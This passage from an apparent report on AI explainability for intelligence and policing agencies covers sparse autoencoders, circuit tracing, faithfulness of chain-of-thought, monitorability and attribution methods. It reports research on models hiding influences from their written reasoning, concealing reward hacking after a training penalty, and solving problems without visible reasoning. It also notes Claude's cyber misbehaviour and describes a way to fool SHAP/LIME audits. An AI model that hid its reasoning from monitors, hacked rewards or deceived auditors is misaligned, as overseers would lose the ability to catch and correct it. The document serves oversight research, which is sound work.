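The squared difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The rest of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Suppose λ is 0.5. A perfect copy that needs 40 features with strengths adding up to 20 has a loss of 0.5 × 20 = 10. A copy that uses three features with strengths adding up to 8, and has a squared error of 2, has a loss of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes the autoencoder toward the imperfect copy with three features. This makes the result short enough to read, but leaves out part of the activations.

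To label one of the autoencoder's features, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers forced it far above its normal strength, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the label was right. Researchers never test most features this way. A feature labelled "weapons" may also respond to kitchen knives in recipes, and nobody will notice without looking at those passages too.

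Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and seeing how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that using one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that the usual scores understate the loss, because an autoencoder could capture only half of the features, or a tenth, and still raise the prediction error only slightly.

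### Tracing one answer

An autoencoder shows which concepts are active at one point in the model but not how they led to the answer. Researchers use *circuit tracing* to try to find the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

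Researchers trained a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the model's neuron layers compute instead of only copying their activations. For a given text, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and recorded whatever the network failed to reproduce as separate error terms. They then deleted weak links and merged similar features until they had a diagram that a person could follow.

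The model completed one text, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate others that favoured the word "Austin". A weaker route also ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the answer did not come from a single chain of steps.

Since the diagram describes an imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and inserting features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". Few post-hoc explanations get such a direct check. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from Goodfire, another interpretability company, tested the method on a simple mechanism that was already known.

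The Dallas diagram was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they wrote that even then they had captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on an 18-layer research model, the full imitation chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model drew on at each step. If a model rated a tip as urgent because it relied on one sentence and ignored the rest, circuit tracing could show what the model did with that sentence but not why it relied on that one.

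A quarter is probably too optimistic for an agency's documents. The researchers chose their own texts, and most were short. Anthropic reported at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a text of a few dozen words. Each diagram explains only one or a few output tokens. A five-page assessment has about 3,000 tokens, so tracing all of them at three hours each would take one person more than four working years. Better software will reduce the time, and many tokens need no explanation, but nobody could routinely trace answers this way for a tip line.

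The two papers do not show whether larger models are harder to explain. The imitation had up to 10 million features for the research model and up to 30 million for Haiku, so a comparison cannot separate the effect of the model's size from that of the imitation's size. Explaining a larger model would probably take more work, since a model that represents more concepts needs more features, and each feature needs a label.

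### From complete accounts to partial readings

The laboratories that led this research have since changed their aims. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a *linear probe* at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers set the weights using examples with and without harmful intent, so the probe is built to detect only that. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that by the end of the year the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

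Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. Lindsey writes that interpretability has become urgent because Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and because reading a model's text may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

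Two of the teams best placed to produce a complete account of a large model no longer have that as their main goal, so an agency shouldn't sign a contract today assuming that one will be available before the contract ends. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, describes what the field has yet to solve.

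Partial readings have improved, however. A newer tool, the *Jacobian lens*, puts what a model represents at its middle layers into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later value would change if each activation changed slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives a fixed conversion from activations to words, which anyone with access to the model can apply to a new text. On the Dallas question, a good lens should produce "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by discarding groups of activations that gave noisy results and filtering out spurious words. In their tests, the new version more reliably identified the intermediate concepts a model used. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

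Using a lens is much quicker than making a circuit diagram, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If the lens shows "weapon" while a model processes a tip, the model has represented the concept but may not have used it in the rating. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the concept and see whether the rating changed, as they did with Texas. Sparse autoencoders are also still used for this kind of work, and in the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool.

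### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

Circuit tracing has also shown why asking a model for its reasons afterwards is risky. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, together giving 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was plausible and arithmetically correct but not what the network had done.

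Written reasoning is more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it before the answer and can use it in later steps. When a problem is too long for a single pass through the model's layers, some of the work has to appear in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore suggested in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text could be monitored for signs that an AI system intends to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might be fragile.

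Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. The researchers then check whether it does.

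Some answers change by chance, and a careful test allows for this. Suppose that in a test of 100 questions with four options each, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to the two options that were neither the first answer nor the hint. That is about five chance changes for each of those two options, so about five of the moves to the hinted option were probably chance too, which leaves about 35 due to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in ten cases, the score is 10 out of 35, or 29%, rather than 10 out of 40, or 25%.

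In an early version of the test, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. On questions about people of different social groups, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, a result that would give a police force particular reason to worry.

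*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with the long training in written reasoning that the models of 2023 lacked, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. One hint was a note saying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a system. When the models used that hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

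A different test gave much more favourable results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues planted no hints. They asked models whether one river is longer than another, for example, and then asked the same question with the rivers swapped. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave reasons each time, which cannot all have been the real basis for the answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it used written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore almost never contradicted itself in this way, although it left out three hints in four in the earlier test. A supplier could quote either figure as evidence of its model's faithfulness, so an agency should ask which test produced it.

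The hint test is closer to an analyst's situation. Suppose a file begins with a note that the head of station believes the source is a fabricator. The model gives the same verdict and cites two dates as inconsistent. An analyst who checks the dates may well find that they are inconsistent, but cannot see that the model would have called the same source credible without the note.

Written reasoning can still help catch misconduct even if a model scores low on hints. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but long, complicated misconduct is harder to plan without leaving a trace. Monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The underlying paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposes three types of test, one of which, like the hint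 test, changes the input.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data, along with code for their score, g-mean². The score is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The release also includes a way to filter out questions on which chance far outweighs the effect of the change.

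### A penalty that reached the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, a developer might be tempted to train it to look better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) presents evidence that this can backfire. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one small training run, which was not part of any released model, the penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

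*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that terms to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning over the course of training, while the characteristics of its solutions that pointed to hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those characteristics, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have concluded that its behaviour was improving.

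In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed those mentions. The run was small, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini 4 itself takes shortcuts without mentioning them. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google's announcement of the model, gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

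An agency that customises a model could make the same mistake without noticing. If analysts rate the model's reasoning for professional tone, or mark it down for mentioning a suspect's religion, and the agency then trains the model on those ratings, the model will probably mention religion less often, but religion might influence its assessments as much as before.

### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

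Models can also do more of their work without writing. The Dallas question was a small example, since the network went through Texas without producing the word. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied what makes this ability grow, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. They looked at models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, when it learns from a huge collection of documents:

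perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave each of those tokens a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some design changes also improve this kind of reasoning.

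This puts developers in a difficult position, because they have always worked to lower perplexity when building language models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish such evidence for their own models. The post also cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This lets it do more computation without writing it out.

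Other results from 2026 fit this account. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, found in its own tests that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

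Wang and colleagues also measured *controllability*, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. The more control a model has, the less trustworthy that reasoning is as evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that their control decreased with more training after the first stage. In November, however, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a large part of that later training, can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. They describe both of their measures as imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor could catch, but expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

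A buyer may learn only after the purchase how much control a model has over its written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it did not exist yet.

There is some evidence that developers can reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the output. Their measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning C reduces one's uncertainty about the output Y:

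I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to rate a tip as urgent or not, H(Y) is one bit, and reasoning that always reveals the rating in advance has one bit of mutual information with the rating. The method needs no monitor or labelled examples, so it avoids the kind of pressure that caused problems in Google's run. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and all three improved. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

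The training would help someone who wants a warning before a model does harm, but it would help less in explaining why the model gave its answer. Reasoning that ends "so this tip is urgent" predicts the rating perfectly, whatever produced the rating, so a rationalisation can be as informative about the output as a true account. One would want to see the planted-hint test repeated on the trained models before concluding that the training makes their reasoning more faithful.

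### What a customer can see

Most research on model internals was done by people who had the model's weights, and a police force that buys a commercial model usually does not get them. It uses the model through an *application programming interface* (API), which sends text to the developer's computers and returns text. The force therefore cannot record activations, apply a lens or trace a circuit. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a University of Leeds study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) conclude that these methods are "not available at all" for proprietary models. They see little reason to expect that to change, since vendors have strong commercial motives to keep the internals secret.

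Even the written reasoning may not reach the customer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it withheld the full reasoning and showed users a model-written summary, which can leave something out. Relins and Birks argue that a fluent justification is worse than an obviously missing one, because an officer reading a risk summary cannot tell whether the reasons given are the real basis or just the most plausible story. The hint experiments support this argument, though they also show that models sometimes mention what influenced their answers.

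An agency can still run its own version of the hint test through the API, because the test needs only inputs and outputs. It could take an old case file, change only the person's nationality, and submit each version 50 times. If the model rates the person as high-risk in 31 runs with one nationality and 12 with the other, nationality changes the rating, whether or not the justifications mention it. The result applies only to that file and that version of the model. Relins and Birks note that any change to a model's training may alter such patterns unpredictably, so the agency would have to repeat the test after every update and record which version produced each assessment.

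It can also treat the written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the model cites two inconsistent dates, an analyst can look them up. The assessment loses its support if the dates are wrong, but correct dates give it some support even if they did not influence the model's answer. The analyst can then defend the conclusion from the evidence in the file without knowing how the model reached it.

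An agency that needs to see inside a model could run one with published weights on its own computers. Its engineers would then have the same kind of access that researchers have, but they would have to do the research themselves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code and ready-made lenses, with a demonstration on Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Western intelligence service might not want a Chinese model to handle its files.

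The other possibility is to ask the developer. Anthropic's researchers already investigate what happened inside Claude when it misbehaved, and could in principle do the same for a customer's disputed assessment. They would need the exact text the model received. For an intelligence agency, that text might be an intercepted letter or a report from a human source, which the agency could show only to people with the right security clearance.

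## Do explanations help officers and analysts catch a system's mistakes?

Narrow systems such as the border score work from a fixed list of facts about a person, so a program can put a number beside each fact to show how much that fact raised or lowered the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this method, *feature attribution*, one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. An officer might use it to catch a mistake. If the numbers show that a one-way ticket raised the score, but the passenger is holding a return, the system has the wrong data. This works only if the numbers reflect what the model did and the officer is willing to question them.

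### Dividing a score among the facts

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for cases close to the original.

The main alternative comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide what a group of players earns together, and researchers now use it to divide a model's output among the facts about a case. SHAP is the most widely used software for this. The credit for fact *i*, out of *n* facts, is:

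φᵢ = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the system's score given only the facts in S, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing the facts one at a time, recording how much each changes the score, and averaging that change over every possible order.

Suppose a system gives an airline passenger a risk score of 10 by default, 30 if she bought her ticket with cash, 20 if she is travelling one way, and 70 if both are true. These two facts can be considered in only two orders.

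| Order | Added by cash | Added by one-way trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cash first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| One-way trip first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (the credit) | 35 | 25 |

The credits add up to 60, the difference between her score and the default, but they don't show how much the score depends on the two facts occurring together. If each fact had only its own effect, they would add 20 and 10 points and bring her score to 40. The other 30 points appear only when both facts are present, and the method splits them equally between the two.

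An officer could easily make a mistake here. Suppose the agency searches everyone who scores 40 or more, and the passenger shows that she has a return ticket. The officer subtracts the 25 points for the one-way trip, gets 45 and searches her. With the return ticket entered, the system would have scored her 30, and she would not have been searched.

A different system, in which cash always adds 35 points and a one-way trip always adds 25, would produce the same explanation for this passenger. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this for methods whose credits add up as Shapley values do. Models that behave very differently can receive identical attributions, so a person who relies on the attribution alone can do no better than guess at the answers to some questions about what would happen if a fact changed. The officer needs to rerun the case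 with the ticket corrected to learn how the return ticket affects the score.

### Why explanations of the same score disagree

The credits also depend on the passenger chosen for comparison. The example compares her with someone who paid by card and has a return ticket. On a route where everybody pays cash, an engineer might reasonably compare her with a cash buyer who has a return ticket and scores 30. Cash then gets a credit of zero and the one-way trip gets 40. Both calculations are correct, but an officer would read them as contradictory explanations of why the system flagged her.

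*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey recount tests of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the factors in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

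*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that predicted which borrowers would default. The overall rankings from SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten facts, but LIME's top fact, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. This was one dataset, and eight shared facts are too few for a reliable correlation. Still, if an agency's screen showed only the main reason, that reason would have depended on whether its software used SHAP or LIME.

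Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. They want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the choices behind it, including what the case was compared with. Their argument is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an officer with a queue of cars. It does suggest that an agency should settle on the method and the comparison before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever explanation looks best.

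Some disagreement would remain even then. Suppose nearly everyone who pays cash also buys at an airport counter. A model that relies on cash and another that relies on the counter will flag almost the same people, and both may be equally accurate. A ranking of these two facts is faithful if it puts first the one the model relies on, stable if it stays the same when the agency replaces one good model with another, and complete if it always puts the two facts in some order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be all three, whatever the type of model.

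An agency can avoid the contradiction by showing overlapping facts as a group, such as "cash or counter purchase", instead of ranking every fact separately. If it does rank them all, it should expect the stated reasons to change when it retrains the model, even if the system still flags the same people. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes models that agree in their predictions but receive different SHAP explanations.

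### Explanations that conceal a factor

Someone who wants to hide a factor can change how the explanation represents it without touching the model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on US census data and then changed only how the explanation represented age or race. For one person, age was the most important factor in a prediction about income, with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width, age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37. In the most extreme cases, age moved by 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the reported importance of race to almost nothing.

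Grouping ages into bands is ordinary data preparation, so an auditor's finding it would not prove bad faith. Similarly, a border agency might group nationalities by continent to keep the screen readable. The explanation could then show nationality as having little influence even if the model treated travellers from two neighbouring countries very differently.

It is less clear how often this happens by accident. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) also grouped ages while keeping the model fixed. Across the six set-ups tested, SHAP credits changed substantially in 45% to 94% of cases while the predicted class stayed the same. But the order of importance hardly changed, and the top three facts typically stayed the same. An officer who read only the top three would therefore rarely have noticed a difference, but a court relying on the exact numbers could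 have been misled.

In the same tests, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researcher repeated the calculation on an unchanged case. An agency that uses LIME should store the explanation the officer saw, because one generated for a complaint two months later may differ.

A dishonest supplier can go further and build a model that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the model discriminates on real cases but behaves fairly on unrealistic ones, so the explanation shows mostly the fair behaviour. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of this research, such deception remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc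 explanations instead of inspecting the model. An overseer looking for discrimination can instead use the nationality swap suggested earlier for language models, provided the cases are realistic.

### Accepting wrong advice and refusing right advice

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the officer acts on it sensibly. Automation bias is the better-known danger, but people also reject advice they should have taken, an error called *algorithm aversion*. Military history has deadly examples of both. In 2003, the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft made errors that contributed to two accidents, which killed three people. Crews' habit of leaving the system on its automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the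 crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

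People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this.

Changing an answer may have been reasonable, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to doubt their own answers. The curve measures how much people relied on the AI, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

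In the later study, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill in practice.

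Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have shown it. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. No one has yet repeated the test with serving border officers or intelligence analysts.

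The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets almost exactly match the total number of easier rounds in which they had any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the answer they had already given. A cadet who was right at first and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

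Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. In the experiment, an adviser's being labelled as tested had no bearing on whether its advice was right, but the cadets' habit of giving more weight to tested advisers would be useful in an agency that reported test results honestly.

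A system's success can make its rare errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct alerts in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Neither aircraft study could measure what happens when a system gives no alert, because participants always made their own identification first.

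### Does adding an explanation help?

The aircraft studies gave participants recommendations without explanations. The broadest evidence on the effect of explanations comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Showing an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

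Two experiments in the collection suggest why. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine. If so, an explanation cannot make up for an officer's inability to judge a case, and security services often want AI for the cases their staff judge badly.

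The newer evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. As of October, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar: people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. This time, experiments that showed people an explanation had larger gains over people alone. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

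Explanations can increase a team's accuracy gain over people working alone without helping people catch more of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, officers overrule it 20 times, correcting five of its ten errors but replacing 15 right answers with wrong ones, which leaves 80 right. If explanations persuade the officers to accept every answer, they get 90 right but catch none of the model's errors. A minister might welcome the higher accuracy, but she could no longer describe the officers as a safeguard against the model's errors.

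Researchers have to look separately at the cases where the system was wrong to find out whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or demand too much effort, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made people check the output independently worked best.

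That fits the limits of attributions. An officer can compare "one-way ticket" with the ticket in the passenger's hand, and so may catch false data. But if the facts are true and the model gives cash too much weight, the explanation will look reasonable, and the officer has no way of knowing what the right weight would be. An agency could measure the effect of explanations on its own staff by planting wrong outputs in training exercises, showing explanations to half the officers, and comparing how many errors each half catches.

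### What British intelligence staff wanted to know

In intelligence work, the person who acts on a finding is often several steps away from the system that produced it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, asked the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) how analysts should present AI-derived findings to senior officials. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people from government. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election, using invented outputs from a classification system.

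The officials examined the AI findings much more sceptically than they would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could interpret and asked for confirmation from sources people could follow. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

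The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who understood the technology led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One participant said of the exercise, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Participants thought it essential to have an expert in the room.

This caution seems to contradict the evidence of automation bias, perhaps because the settings were very different. The officials had time and colleagues with them, and researchers were watching. Hughes et al. acknowledge that people may behave differently under observation. An officer who has seven seconds to decide and a queue waiting may be less careful.

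Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach. Every reader would get an assessment in plain language, and those who wanted the error rates and technical limits could ask for them. Analysts would combine a model's accuracy and its past consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would influence their choice of words from the Probability Yardstick, a standard British scale that ties terms such as "likely" to ranges of probability. Most participants thought a final report only needed to say that AI had been used. One worried that more detail about a tool would lead readers to give its findings extra weight.

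A single rating is easy to read but can mislead about a particular case. A model might be right 95% of the time on Russian-language messages and 60% of the time on a dialect it has rarely met. If nine messages in ten are in Russian, its overall accuracy is 91.5%, and a minister who relied on that figure when reading about an intercept in the dialect would be far too confident. The analyst should use the accuracy for that kind of message, if anyone has measured it.

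Confirmation from a second source protects a decision only if that source is independent. If a model has already processed an informant's report and an analyst then cites the same report to support the model's finding, the agency has counted the report twice. An analyst who looks for support after seeing the AI's answer is also open to confirmation bias, which Hughes and colleagues list as a risk.

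### Is checking an analysis the same as redoing it?

When a language model writes the assessment, confirming it as the officials demand could take as much work as producing it. Relins and Birks argued in July 2026 that human review fails for this reason. A narrow tool leaves the officer a separate job. If it gives a face match, for example, the officer adds what the tool could not know, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison that day. A general-purpose model does the analyst's own job. To find an error in its assessment, they argue, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out. A reviewer who can do either did not need the model, and unless she already knows the right analysis, a meaningful check means repeating the work.

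By this argument, an agency cannot both save its analysts' time and have them check the output properly. Fluent writing makes the problem worse. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A reviewer can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Suppose a model reads 600 reports and writes five pages with 40 references to specific paragraphs. An analyst can check every reference in two hours at three minutes each, while reading all the reports at ten minutes each would take 100 hours. She doesn't need a view on what the assessment should have concluded to see that a cited paragraph does not support a sentence. One of Hughes and colleagues' interviewees wanted language models to cite sources accurately for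 this reason. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking outputs by hand could use up the time saved, and it easily would if the model cited whole documents instead of paragraphs.

References don't help an analyst find what the model left out. Suppose the model searches 10,000 intercepted messages and picks 20 as relevant. Reading the 20 takes an hour, and any false alarms among them will be obvious. To look for missed messages, the analyst could read a random 300 of the rest. If none is relevant, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remainder are, which still allows for nearly 100 missed messages. To lower that limit to ten, she would have to read about 3,000 and find none relevant, which is close to a third of the work the model was supposed to save.

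*AutoAnalysis* shows where checking a sample works well. Its agents processed 15,495 records, and a second agent, built on another company's model, audited 30 papers at each stage. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. Even with no errors in a sample of 30, up to about 10% of all the papers could contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues can accept that because a few wrong figures barely change an average over 1,955 results. An agency could accept a similar rate in a survey of extremist websites, but not in a file used to decide whether to put one person under surveillance.

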